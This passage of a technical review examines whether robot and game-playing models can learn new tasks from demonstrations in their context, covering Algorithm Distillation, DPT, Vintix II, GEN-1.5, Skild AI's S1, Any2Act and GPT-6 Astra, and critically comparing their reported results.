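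*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick et al., 2026) reports a similar result with real robots. With five successful demonstrations in its prompt, GPT-6 Astra closed a lid in 2 of 10 attempts. With short clips of how to correct a misaligned movement added, it succeeded in 5 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the size of the gain, but the clips probably showed the model something new, because successful demonstrations usually contain few corrections.

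Models do not always improve with experience, even when they have plenty left to learn. The research group Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times, gave them the rulebook and a card database, and encouraged them to take notes. Their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. Since the models had the rules from the start, they mainly needed a better strategy. Li and colleagues found that models discovered a game's rules but failed to plan with them, and Fan and colleagues found that rules carried over from the videos much more reliably than strategies. Models seem to pick up facts from their context more easily than skills.

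The remaining possibility, already raised for GPT-3 and Gato, is that the examples only help the model recognise a task it can already do. If so, a few examples should be enough, whereas a model that learns from the examples should keep improving as long as new ones add useful information.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gives a clear case of recognition. The model had to work out the layout of a small network of connected points from the prompt, then say which point lay two steps to the right. Examples helped even when they came from other networks and so could not have contained the answer. They probably showed the model what to do with a layout it could already work out. The gains levelled off within 32 examples.

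Chung and colleagues tried to separate recognising a kind of problem from learning how to solve it. They kept every question and final answer in their geometry examples but replaced all the reasoning with the first example's. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. They conclude that the models learn procedures from the examples, which may be true, but about half of the larger model's gain between 16 and 128 examples remained with the replaced reasoning, as did almost nine tenths of the smaller model's. Much of the benefit must have come from the questions and answers, or from recognising the kind of problem.

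A cleaner test would use examples whose content the model could not have learned in training. Seeger and colleagues do this by replacing category names in Banking-77 and similar datasets with numbers. A model can infer what "lost card" covers from the label itself, but it can learn what "41" means only from the examples. A control task could do the same by giving its buttons unfamiliar functions. The chess and crossword tasks in LMAct follow rules that appeared many times in the models' training data, so failure to improve at them is weak evidence about whether a model could learn a new skill. Ruoss and colleagues thought that pretraining or fine-tuning models on recordings of an expert followed by an imitation might be quite effective.

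## Training a model to learn from its context

Gato learned from recordings of agents that already knew their tasks. In these recordings the current scene usually determines the next action, so the network rarely needed an earlier episode to predict it. Several groups have since built training data in which a model has to use its context to predict well. Most of their networks are small and play simple games, but their results help show whether a longer context window alone would have been enough for Gato.

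### Imitating an agent that improves

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a reward when it does well, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the rewarded actions more likely. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, wanted a transformer that could improve in this way with its weights frozen. Their method has three steps:

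1. Run a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks, and save each agent's whole history, from its first random moves to skilled play.
2. Cut stretches of several episodes out of these histories, and train a transformer to predict each action from everything before it.
3. Freeze the weights and put the transformer into a new task with an empty context, adding each observation, action and reward as it plays.

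In the second step, the transformer minimises

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_w(a_{n,t}\mid h_{n,t},\,o_{n,t}),$$

where $w$ stands for the transformer's weights, $a_{n,t}$ is the action that the agent on task $n$ took at step $t$, $o_{n,t}$ is what it observed, and $h_{n,t}$ is its history up to then. Gato's training objective was much the same. The difference is that these agents get better as the sequence goes on. To predict the next action, the transformer has to work out how the agent is playing now and what it will change after its latest rewards. When the transformer later continues a sequence of its own, it continues to improve.

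In Dark Room, one of the test environments, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid, and it sees only its own coordinates. A harder version hides a key and a door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of these and became nearly optimal on test tasks that were mostly new to it. The new tasks differed only in the hidden locations, and the grid and controls stayed the same.

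Laskin and colleagues also trained an identical transformer on expert recordings alone, the set-up closest to Gato's. It failed to explore and improve in most of the environments. They then gave both transformers recordings of agents at various stages of training as a starting point. The expert-trained one stayed at roughly the recorded agent's level, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal. Gato was at a further disadvantage because its sequences contained no rewards to indicate which attempts had worked.

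### Why the window must span several episodes

An agent in Dark Room learns little within a single episode. It improves from one episode to the next by going back to the square where it last found a reward. A context window shorter than an episode contains only part of the current search, so the transformer cannot learn how the agent uses earlier results.

When Laskin and colleagues trained versions with different context lengths on one of the grid environments, improvement began once the window held about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. At three tokens per step, four episodes of the key-and-door task come to 600 tokens, which would have fit into Gato's window. Four of Gato's real stacking episodes would take about 250,000 tokens. Laskin and colleagues consider long episodes the main limitation of their method, and they think Gato probably did not learn by trial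 and error because its window was short. But the expert-trained transformer in their own comparison also failed, which suggests that a longer window would not have been enough.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, show what happens when useful experience drops out of the window. Their agent makes 50 choices among options with unknown average payouts, goes through a stretch of meaningless steps, then makes 50 more choices. A transformer with a short window lost the payout information and had to explore again. One with a long window handled the 50 meaningless steps used in training, but did much worse with 100 or 200. A third version, which compresses older experience into a fixed number of learned tokens, handled all three lengths. The past is easy to compress in this task, though, because a few averages summarise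 it completely. The compressed version saved less computation on the key-and-door task, which Ma and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of preserving useful information there.

Algorithm Distillation also needs unusual data. According to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), collecting enough learning histories can mean training thousands of agents on different tasks. That is quick on a small grid but would be very slow on a real robot arm.

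### Demonstrations of a new game

Demonstrations are easier to collect than learning histories. Raparthy and colleagues, who compared single-episode and multi-episode training, then tested how well multi-episode training transfers to different games. They trained on 12 tasks each from MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks, and Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games also in Gato's training data. The four held-out Procgen games were *Climber*, *Ninja*, *Plunder* and *Jumper*, so a model that had practised eating smaller fish and dodging enemy fire now had to jump between ledges. The rules, goals and visuals were new, and only the set of possible actions stayed the same.

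With a context window of 2,048 tokens, the model received between one and seven expert demonstrations. Its scores generally rose with each one, and it did much worse with none. The demonstrations came from the same level that the model then had to play, so in a maze they showed it the route. Copying the expert's moves was not quite enough, because the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random and pushed the player off the demonstrated path. A simple program that looked up the current position in the demonstrations and copied the expert's move did worse than the model on most of the games, though it was competitive on *Plunder*.

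Raparthy and colleagues then varied the training and measured the effect on unseen dungeon tasks after a single demonstration.

| What they varied | Effect on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Chance that a training sequence includes two episodes of the same level | Best when every sequence did |
| Random disturbances in the training games | Better with them, even when the test had none |
| Number of training levels | Improved from 2,000 to 30,000, then levelled off |
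| Number of training tasks | Improved from one to eight, then levelled off |
| Number of weights | Improved up to 30 million, then levelled off |

Two expert episodes of the same level are identical without random disturbances, so the transformer only needs to copy the demonstration. Adding disturbances makes the episodes differ, so it has to learn what to do in a situation that resembles one in the demonstration.

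On the games it had trained on, the model did about as well without a demonstration as with one, because it already had those skills in its weights. Some of its good results on new tasks also came from its weights. In two large mazes it rarely made the demonstrated moves but still scored fairly well, probably because it had practised on a smaller maze. In other tasks it matched most of the expert's moves and still failed, because one wrong turn led into a trap. On a level with streams of lava to cross, it neither followed the demonstration nor succeeded.

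### Predicting the best action

Algorithm Distillation trains a model to do somewhat better than the behaviour in its context. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained their Decision Pretrained Transformer (DPT) to predict the best action directly. Each training example contains a record of interactions with a task, which may come from expert or random play, and a separate situation from the same task for which the model must predict the best action.

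If $D$ is the record and $s$ the situation, the most accurate possible prediction is

$$P(a\mid s,D)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid D)\,\pi^*_\tau(a\mid s),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the tasks that training might present and $\pi^*_\tau$ is the best way to act in task $\tau$. In effect, the model estimates which task it is in and acts accordingly. When the record is short, many tasks are still plausible and the sampled actions vary, so the model explores without any training in exploration. Statisticians know this strategy as posterior sampling. Lee and colleagues proved that a slightly modified DPT follows it exactly, assuming that the network fits its training distribution perfectly.

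DPT was tested on 20 goal positions in Dark Room that were missing from its training. The records in its context came from random movement that earned an average reward of 1.1 per episode, while DPT earned 61.5. If the random movement had ever reached the goal, DPT went straight to it. The method requires knowing the best action during training, but using the actions of ordinary trained agents instead lowered performance only slightly.

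Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, scaled this approach to a network of 928 million weights, about three quarters of Gato's size. They trained it on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, driving and building heating, and held out 46 others. They scored it so that 0% matches random behaviour and 100% matches the agent that supplied the demonstrations. With up to 2,500 steps of demonstration in its context, Vintix II averaged 102% on the unseen driving tasks, 100% on a set of industrial-style control problems, and 92% and 78% on two sets of building-energy tasks.

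The original Vintix, which the same group had trained by Algorithm Distillation, did worse than Vintix II even with twice as much demonstration. Polubarov and colleagues report that Vintix II improved on it by 63% on the unseen Meta-World tasks, 17% on two-handed manipulation and 4% on simulated walking and running. Vintix II also scored 8.2% higher on the Meta-World tasks than REGENT, the model that looks up relevant examples. That comparison is rougher because REGENT's scores come from its own paper, which used different demonstrators and a different way of setting goals.

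Vintix II makes Gato's small size a less convincing explanation for Gato's failure to use prompts. It also weakens the argument that Gato's short context window was to blame. Vintix II's window is only four times as long, at 4,096 tokens, but it holds forty 100-step Meta-World demonstrations because each step's observation, action and reward are packed into a single token. An average Meta-World episode took up 35 of Gato's windows. Some of that difference comes from Vintix II's shorter episodes, and the packing is easier for Vintix II because it receives short lists of numbers instead of camera images. Still, a denser encoding could have fit far more of some demonstrations into Gato's 1,024 tokens.

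A model can score well on unseen tasks without learning from the demonstrations. In eight of the ten domains, Vintix II did about as well when it started with an empty context. Those held-out tasks may have been close to its training tasks, or it may have learned them by trial and error. It did worse without demonstrations on Meta-World and two-handed manipulation. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are still weak at exploring for themselves.

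Tasks from an entirely new domain still require more training. Vintix II has a separate input and output module for each group of tasks that share the same observations and actions, so a robot with a different set of joints would need new modules. *One for All* (He, Dong et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that the transformer itself could be shared across domains. The paper constructs a transformer with fixed weights in which each layer carries out one step of a standard method for estimating how much reward to expect from a situation. The same weights work across domains if the reward estimates belong to one mathematical family of functions. This result covers only estimating rewards, and an agent also has to choose better actions.

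### Recalling an environment or learning it

The sum in DPT's formula runs over tasks from the training distribution. A model that follows the formula closely has learned to recognise tasks, and the sum has no term for a task unlike anything in training. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse when training will produce such a model and when it will produce one that learns from its context. They study world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action.

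A world model can store each training environment in its weights and use the context only to identify the current one. Or it can predict directly from what happened earlier in the context. For a context of $T$ steps in a new environment, Wang and colleagues derive upper limits on the error of each strategy:

$$\text{recognising}\le\min\!\left(\frac{c\,(|\mathcal{E}|-1)}{\sqrt T},\,D\right)+m,\qquad \text{learning}\le\frac{C}{\sqrt T}.$$

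Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of training environments, $D$ is the largest difference between any two of them, $m$ is the mismatch between the new environment and the most similar stored one, and $c$ is a constant. $C$ grows with the number of possible states, observations and actions.

Recognition becomes harder with more training environments because there are more candidates to tell apart. Learning from the context does not, because its error limit does not depend on $|\mathcal{E}|$. During training, $m$ is close to zero because the model has stored every environment. Recognition therefore predicts better when there are only a few environments, and training rewards it. With thousands of varied but simple environments, reading the context predicts better. In a new environment, the error from recognition can never fall below $m$ however long the context is, while the limit for learning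 from the context keeps falling. On this account, Gato's hundreds of tasks may have been too few or too much alike for it to learn from its context.

With long training, a model can go back to recalling its training environments instead of learning from context, because its weights store those environments more and more accurately. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* also warns that the ability to learn from context can fade with further training.

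The theory predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. Wang and colleagues compare upper limits on error, and the actual errors could rank differently. The limit for learning also holds only for very long contexts. For a grid of 81 cells and five actions, allowing a 5% chance that the limit fails, their condition requires about 6.8 million steps, whereas the transformers in Dark Room learned within a few episodes.

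### A world model under unfamiliar rules

*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether a frozen world model uses its context. The main environment is a grid with obstacles in which a hidden rule changes how the player moves. One rule rotates every movement command by 90 degrees, another adds a wind that pushes the player south, and another makes the player bounce off walls. The model trained on nine such rules, one at a time. The test used ten pairs of rules that had not appeared together in training, such as rotated commands plus wind.

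The context consisted of transitions, each an image, a random action and the resulting image. The model predicted the player's next position correctly 31.6% of the time with no transitions and 69.3% of the time with 256. Yan and colleagues altered the context in a separate run to find out what the model was using.

| Context | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1% |
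| Right rules, different map | 69.1% |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0% |
| Right rules, actions shifted to the next record | 40.2% |
| One transition repeated 256 times | 36.8% |

The model evidently relied on the effects of each action, not on the map's appearance. It did worse with transitions from the wrong rules than with no context, as one would expect of a model that relies on its context. Repeating one transition to fill the same amount of context helped little, so the information in the examples mattered more than their number.

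In another test, Yan and colleagues withheld one variant of a rule from training at a time. One variant blocked sideways movement on even-numbered rows. Training had included similar gates, for instance on odd-numbered rows. With 256 transitions in the model's context, overall accuracy under this rule rose from 66.8% to 87.3%. But accuracy on the moves that the gate should have blocked fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, because the model predicted that the player would pass through. Most of the transitions in its context probably showed ordinary movement, which may have strengthened its prediction that every move succeeds.

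More pretraining made the same context more useful. The model from the smallest training run gained nothing from 256 transitions, while the model from the largest gained 34.5 percentage points. Yan and colleagues also had a planner use the model's predictions to steer the player to a goal. In this test, the benefit of context peaked at 45.9 points in a medium-sized run and fell to 26.6 in the largest. Prediction error on the unseen pairs, measured in the model's internal representation, also rose in the larger runs, while error on the training rules fell. This looks like a mild form of the overtraining problem, although the model was still using its context.

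### From small networks to large ones

The largest of Yan and colleagues' grid models has about 790,000 weights, and Raparthy and colleagues' models have at most 310 million. Raparthy and colleagues saw gains level off at eight tasks and 30 million weights, but this may be specific to their 12 similar dungeon tasks, and it is a poor basis for predicting how a much larger model would respond to thousands of tasks. Vintix II is the closest to a generalist model in size and range, but Polubarov and colleagues note that it trained on less than one token per weight, compared with the roughly 20 that researchers recommend for language models. More data might improve it considerably.

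It is also unclear whether large models need specially arranged training sequences, since GEN-1.5 did without them. The small experiments show that such sequences can produce in-context learning of actions, but not that they are necessary. None of these models trained on text, photographs and control data together, as Gato did. A generalist model can predict much of that mixture from its weights alone, and nobody knows what share of the training data would have to depend on context for the model to learn a new movement from its prompt.

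## Robots that learn a task from one demonstration

Between August and November 2026, three groups reported robot models that can attempt a new task after one demonstration, with their weights unchanged. Reed and colleagues had wanted Gato to do this. The three models differ in how much of their training depended on context, a question the experiments with small networks left open. Only GEN-1.5 had no special training in using prompts. Skild AI, another robotics company, trained its model S1 on examples in which only a demonstration specified the task. Any2Act, a joint project of the robot maker Galbot and several universities, learned from pairs of recordings of the same task.

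### A window of 30 seconds

GEN-1.5 receives camera video and sensor readings and produces movement commands 100 times a second. Its context window holds 30 seconds of this input. A 20-second stacking episode that filled 61 of Gato's context windows would take up two thirds of GEN-1.5's. To show the model a task, a person typically performs it once with a pair of handheld grippers. The 3- to 12-second recording goes into the window, and the robot's latest observations fill the rest.

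The 59% average for prompting had a standard deviation of 10 points. The ten tasks included opening a jar, working a zipper and taking money out of a wallet. Generalist AI does not say how many times the robot attempted each one. The company describes the tasks as simple and short, and it calls the prompted skills more brittle than fine-tuned ones, though the robot could recover from some mistakes.

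Fine-tuning the same model with one gradient step on a minute of recordings gave 66.5% success on a held-out task, and ten steps on five minutes gave the 83% average. In some cases, prompting worked better than fine-tuning for one to five gradient steps on the same demonstrations. A single demonstration in the context window therefore seems to help about as much as the first few steps of fine-tuning, but ten steps are enough to do better.

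GEN-1.5 can also follow two prompts in a row. When the company put separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it into the context window, the robot did one and then the other, with movements in between that neither recording contained. Prompts from a simulator also worked on the real robot, although the pretraining data contained no simulation. In some cases, a person could also prompt the robot with their bare hands in front of its cameras. But two 12-second recordings would leave only six seconds of the window for the robot's own observations, and recordings of a job with many parts would not fit at all.

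Generalist AI did not expect the model to learn from prompts, because it had pretrained GEN-1.5 on random continuous stretches of recorded activity, which never jump suddenly from one scene to another as a prompt does. The company suggests two explanations, both untested. Physical work may share a statistical pattern that researchers have linked to in-context learning in text, where most things are rare but tend to recur in clusters. Or the model may have learned from repetitive work, in which one cycle predicts the next. If the second explanation is right, GEN-1.5's training was much like that of the dungeon-game transformers of Raparthy and colleagues, which needed several episodes in each sequence. A 30-second stretch of someone packing boxes could easily contain several rounds of a short task, but this kind of training would not help with a task longer than the window.

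It is unclear how new the ten tasks were. Generalist AI says it did not build them into the pretraining data, but also that it prompts the model without regard to what that data contains. The data was recorded in homes, warehouses and factories, where people often open jars. The company compares prompting to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, draws the same conclusion from the length of the prompts, since 3 to 12 seconds is too short to learn to grasp and handle objects from scratch. Li Yuan nevertheless reports that Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, regards learning a task from one demonstration as the "holy grail" of robotics and GEN-1.5 as the best result on it so far.

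### Training on video prompts

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a model that takes its task from a video. In pretraining, S1 was given a demonstration and had to predict the right actions for a robot in the current scene. The demonstration could come from a different place, camera angle or body, so copying the movements would not work. The company argues that with enough variety in the tasks, the model cannot infer what to do from the scene alone and has to use the video. Many of the tabletop robots that ignored their instructions were trained on less varied tasks, where the scene was enough to show what to do.

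To compare video with language, Skild AI trained two versions of the model on the same data, with the same computation and nearly the same design. One received a video demonstration and the other a written instruction, as an ordinary VLA does. The training data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. On tasks from the pretraining data, the language version succeeded 53% of the time at 1,000 hours, and the video version 43%. Skild AI attributes this to the fact that an instruction is only a few words, whereas a video contains a lot of irrelevant detail that a model trained on little data can wrongly rely on. The video version moved ahead as the data grew. On tasks missing from pretraining, the video version reached 66% success at 100,000 hours and the language version 9%.

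These percentages do not describe whole tasks. Skild AI scored each step separately, and when the robot failed, a person put things right so that it could attempt the next step. Otherwise an early failure would leave the later steps untested. But someone who wants a plant potted needs every step to work. If a task has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each with a probability of 0.66, independently of the others, the chance that it finishes without help is

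$$0.66^{10}\approx 0.016,$$

or fewer than 2 attempts in 100. The real rate could be much higher, since some steps are easier than others and S1 often tries again after a failure, but Skild AI does not report it. Both versions had the same scoring, so it cannot explain the gap between 66% and 9%.

Both sets of test tasks are Skild AI's own, and the company does not say how many tasks they contain, how often the robot attempted each, or how the instructions were worded. One short sentence would omit most of the details of a ten-minute job, so a detailed list of steps might have helped the language version. The gap may therefore reflect a lack of detail in the instructions as well as how the model learned.

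The company then fine-tuned the language version on up to 2,000 demonstrations of new tasks, which people recorded by steering the robot remotely. The fine-tuned model needed about 380 demonstrations to match the 66% that the video version reached with one video, an estimate that Skild AI interpolated between measured points. At 2,000 demonstrations it reached 86%. Skild AI expects the gap between the video version and the fine-tuned model to shrink as it scales up pretraining. The comparison would be more useful if it included S1 fine-tuned on the same recordings, since a model that starts at 66% might need far fewer of them to reach 86%.

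S1's most striking results are on long tasks, which took up to ten minutes and dozens of steps. Given one video of each task, the robot potted a plant, cooked pancakes, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit. It started potting the plant 11 minutes after someone began recording the video. When the video showed a watering can but the table had only a cup of water, the robot used the cup. The company has published these runs as examples, without success rates.

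A ten-minute demonstration is 20 times as long as GEN-1.5's context window. Skild AI has not explained how S1 handles so much video. The model might, for example, keep only a few frames per second or compress older ones. S1 therefore shows that a model can follow a long demonstration, but not how long a context window this requires.

### Following a demonstration four seconds at a time

*Any2Act* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a long context window by giving the model only the part of the demonstration that matches what the robot is doing now. The model receives five moments from that part, from one second before the matching point to three seconds after it, and the arm positions in between. The demonstration can be any length, because the model is never given more than these four seconds at once.

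A separate program, the tracker, compares the robot's camera images with those in the demonstration and picks the moment that matches best. It normally moves only forward through the demonstration. If the robot drops an object, the scene may look like an earlier part of the demonstration again, and the tracker can then go back by up to 15 seconds so that the robot repeats the step. Without the ability to go back, average success across the test tasks fell from 65.1% to 54.1%.

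Unlike the tracker, the model needed training. Companies that collect robot data usually record each task many times, and any two recordings of a task can serve as a training example, with one as the demonstration and the other as the correct response. Because the rooms, objects and positions differ between recordings, the model has to adapt the demonstrated movement instead of replaying it. Ren and colleagues used 1.2 million recordings of about 10,000 tasks, totaling 10,000 hours, which is a tenth of the data in Skild AI's largest run.

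The researchers tested the model on 12 tasks, with 100 attempts each, in rooms that were not in the pretraining data. They chose the tasks after finalizing that data, then checked by hand that none of the 20 most similar groups of recordings for each task had the same goal and objects. Six of the tasks combine skills that the model had mostly practised, such as putting vegetables in a pot and then covering it. The other six need something new, such as handling a cloth bag or pouring with two arms. For these six, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 20 demonstrations of each task.

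| Policy | Fine-tuning for each new combination | Success on new combinations | Fine-tuning for each new skill | Success on new skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any2Act | None | 57.5% | 20 demonstrations | 72.7% |
| Any2Act's design without a demonstration | None | 13.7% | 20 demonstrations | 38.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 (a VLA from Nvidia) | 50 demonstrations | 47.5% | 50 demonstrations | 47.5% |
| π0.5 (a VLA from Physical Intelligence) | 50 demonstrations | 43.0% | 50 demonstrations | 43.2% |
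| Zero-WAM (follows a video) | None | 19.7% | 20 demonstrations | 33.2% |
| HOST (follows a video) | None | 15.7% | 20 demonstrations | 25.0% |

Ren and colleagues stress that Any2Act beat VLAs that had 50 demonstrations of each task. This comparison somewhat favors Any2Act, because all of its 10,000 hours of training data came from the robot model used in the test. The two VLAs started from their public versions, which had probably been trained on little or no data from that robot. The second row of the table is better evidence, because it shows a version that was trained on the same data but given only a written instruction. That version scored 13.7% on the new combinations. The demonstration accounts for most of the difference, much as it did for S1.

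In another experiment, the robot received a demonstration that contradicted its instruction, for instance by showing a different object or order of steps. Success at the instructed task fell from 67.3% to 23.7%. On the two tasks where the order was easiest to confuse, the robot kept to the instructed order in only 14% and 32% of attempts, compared with 96% and 100% with a correct demonstration. The model therefore follows the demonstration even when it conflicts with the instruction.

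More pretraining data helped most where the model had no fine-tuning. Success on the new combinations rose from 13.3% with 400 hours of pretraining to 32.3% with 2,000 and 57.5% with 10,000. The demonstration raised success on these tasks by about five percentage points at 400 hours and by 44 at 10,000. The window was four seconds long throughout, so the model got better at using its contents because of the additional pretraining.

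The short window also keeps the model fast. Any2Act plans two seconds of movement in 0.18 seconds on one data-centre chip. Zero-WAM, which reads the whole demonstration, took almost seven seconds on the same chip, though the two models also differ in other ways. At that speed, a robot has to keep stopping to plan its next movements.

### Similar scores on different tests

The three models' headline scores are close to each other, but they measure different things.

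| | GEN-1.5 | S1 | Any2Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining aimed at following demonstrations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Part of the demonstration in context | All 3 to 12 seconds | Not published | 4 seconds at a time |
| Test tasks | Short, possibly familiar | Unseen | New combinations of mostly familiar skills |
| Unit scored | Whole short task | Single step, with human help after failures | Whole task |
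| Success with one demonstration | 59% | 66% | 57.5% |

A model that finishes 57.5% of multi-step tasks is probably more reliable than one that completes 66% of individual steps, if the tasks are equally hard. They may not be, because Skild AI's tasks include ten-minute jobs, while the recordings in Any2Act's pretraining data average 30 seconds.

GEN-1.5 learned from demonstrations without special training, but in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) writes that this ability does not seem to arise naturally in robot models as it does in language models, and that developers often have to train for it. Paxton also considers the year's published results conclusive evidence that learning from demonstrations can scale up for general handling tasks, but those results are mostly the companies' own. HOST and Zero-WAM both have special training,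 yet they did poorly even after Ren and colleagues retrained them on Any2Act's data. Nobody has yet measured how much special training adds by training the same model with and without it on the same recordings.

The groups disagree about whether a demonstration can teach a new skill. Ren and colleagues think that it shows a robot what to do but cannot supply a skill that pretraining lacked. They fine-tuned every model before testing it on the tasks with new skills, so they did not measure how well a demonstration alone would have worked. Skild AI makes a stronger claim. In *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026), its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, says that after the robot flipped a pancake, the team searched all of its training data for flipping of any kind and found none.

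The pancake is good evidence that S1 can make a movement its training data did not contain under that name. But like opening a jar, the task combines smaller movements, such as sliding a tool under something and turning the wrist, that were surely in so large a dataset. Skild AI credits S1's lead on unseen tasks to both new skills and new combinations, but its 66% average covers both, so it does not show how often S1 succeeds at a truly new movement. S1 also had ten times as much data as Any2Act and may have fewer skills missing, in which case both groups would be right about their own models.

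Skild AI says that other recent robot models that learn from prompts have mostly handled tasks that were short or already in the training data. It includes in this group GEN-1.5 and RoboTTT, which updates some of its weights while in use. Skild AI is a rival with an interest in saying so, but Generalist AI describes its own tasks in much the same way. Pathak told Wessling that S1 is not quite ready for people's homes either.

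### General models at the controls

Commercial multimodal models such as GPT-6 Astra can also control robots, although their developers did not build them for it. The model takes camera images as input and outputs where the gripper should go, and ordinary control software moves the arm there. Because these models have context windows of about a million tokens, researchers can use them to test directly what a long context can do for a robot.

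Simple tasks often need no demonstration. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Show-Harness*, let Gemini 3.1 Pro choose from a short list of small movements, such as moving a few centimetres in one direction or opening the gripper. In 100 attempts with five kinds of object, the model put the object on a plate or in a bowl 89 times. The VLA π0.5, fine-tuned on recordings that included three of the five objects, succeeded 39 times. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, report that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts at ten simulated tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, mostly picking up and placing objects. Those were probably among RoboLab's easier tasks, because *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which tested the model on 12 benchmarks, found only moderate success on RoboLab.

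For tasks like these, a demonstration is useful when the instruction leaves something out. Chen and colleagues tested whether a robot could put away three objects in a particular order, but told it only to tidy up. It got the order right in 20% of attempts. When they showed it a video of a person or a robot doing the job, it got the order right in all 20 attempts. The video supplied the order, a small amount of information, and the robot could already do the rest.

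Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026, *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*) tested GPT-6 Astra on harder movements with real robots. They gave the model a written instruction, either alone or with selected video frames. For one kind of test, they added the demonstrating robot's recorded positions and gripper commands.

| Task | Instruction only | With video | With video and recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
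| Pick up a towel | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (human video) | – |
| Pick up a notebook | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (human video) | – |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (robot video) | 3 of 3 |

With only three attempts per condition, the two successes on a given task would both fall in the video group one time in five even if the video made no difference. The same pattern on all three tasks makes luck an unlikely explanation, though the size of the effect remains very uncertain. On a fourth task, pulling out a plug and putting it back, the video alone did not help. For video with recorded actions, Cheng and colleagues report 2 successes out of 3 in their table but 0 out of 3 in their text, so that task is inconclusive.

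The recorded actions probably helped with the bottle because they filled gaps in the video. The model received 13 frames of the demonstration, and the actions added 205 positions between them. Gato's window held every movement but covered only a moment of the task. Cheng and colleagues had a million-token window, so they had room to include the positions between frames.

Not every test found a benefit. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which one demonstration gave no overall gain when a language model controlled the robot directly. It suggests this may be because earlier methods show the demonstration only once, at the start, while such a robot makes tens to hundreds of decisions per attempt and needs a different part of the demonstration for each. Any2Act's tracker solves the same problem for a specialised model. The choice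 of tasks could also explain the difference, because an average over many tasks that the model can already do, or cannot do at all, would hide a gain on a few. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) warns that most reports on GPT-6 Astra focus on particular benchmarks and so give only a partial picture.

In the large study of GPT-6 Astra, the model used far more demonstrations than would fit in a prompt. Before each test, it studied the benchmark's training demonstrations and wrote what the researchers call a knowledge package, made up of notes, example movements, pictures and small programs that look up a stored movement and adjust it to the current scene. For one benchmark, the package also included complete numerical recordings of the demonstrations. The researchers then froze the package, and the model consulted it during each attempt. On four tasks from SIMPLE, a benchmark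 with a humanoid robot, success rose from 70.8% without the package to 90.8% with it.

Gato's 500 demonstrations would not fit in even the largest current context window. A model that can write and search files does not need them all in context at once, and its weights stay unchanged. But the package helped less as the test tasks became less similar to the demonstrations, and the study lists poor transfer to other tasks among the main limitations. When the package includes demonstrations of the same task, the model already has examples of that task, as a fine-tuned model would.

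The study's highest scores also depend on allowing the model up to ten times the usual number of movements, so that it can notice a failure and try again. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of difficult two-armed tasks, the extra movements roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%. A simulated robot can fail repeatedly without harm, but safety, mechanical wear and time constraints ruled this out on real robots. The researchers also found that demonstrations of real tasks were often expensive or missing.

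### What a long window does not supply

Long context has not solved physical control for these models. In the Galbot team's tests on ten RoboDojo tasks, GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts. It succeeded in 24 when it could approve or correct movements proposed by π0.5, a trained robot policy, which produced 85.6% of the movement in those runs. On a task that required imitating a sorting sequence, GPT-6 Astra alone scored 0 out of 100 for partial progress, and with π0.5 it scored 53. With simulated five-fingered hands, the model often identified the right next step but could not make the fingers carry it out. It averaged 16.6 alone, compared with 44.2 for a π0.5 fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations per task, and the two together reached 61.6.

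In a test similar to a control task with unfamiliar buttons, Chen and colleagues replaced the names of the six directions of movement with arbitrary symbols and let Gemini 3.1 Pro find out by trial what each one did. It worked out only 23.3% of the meanings correctly and finished 1 of 20 attempts. When the prompt explained the symbols, it did almost as well as with the normal names. The obstacle was therefore learning from its own experience, which fit easily in the context window. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed at ARC-AGI-3, which newer models have since mastered, so a current model might do better on this test.

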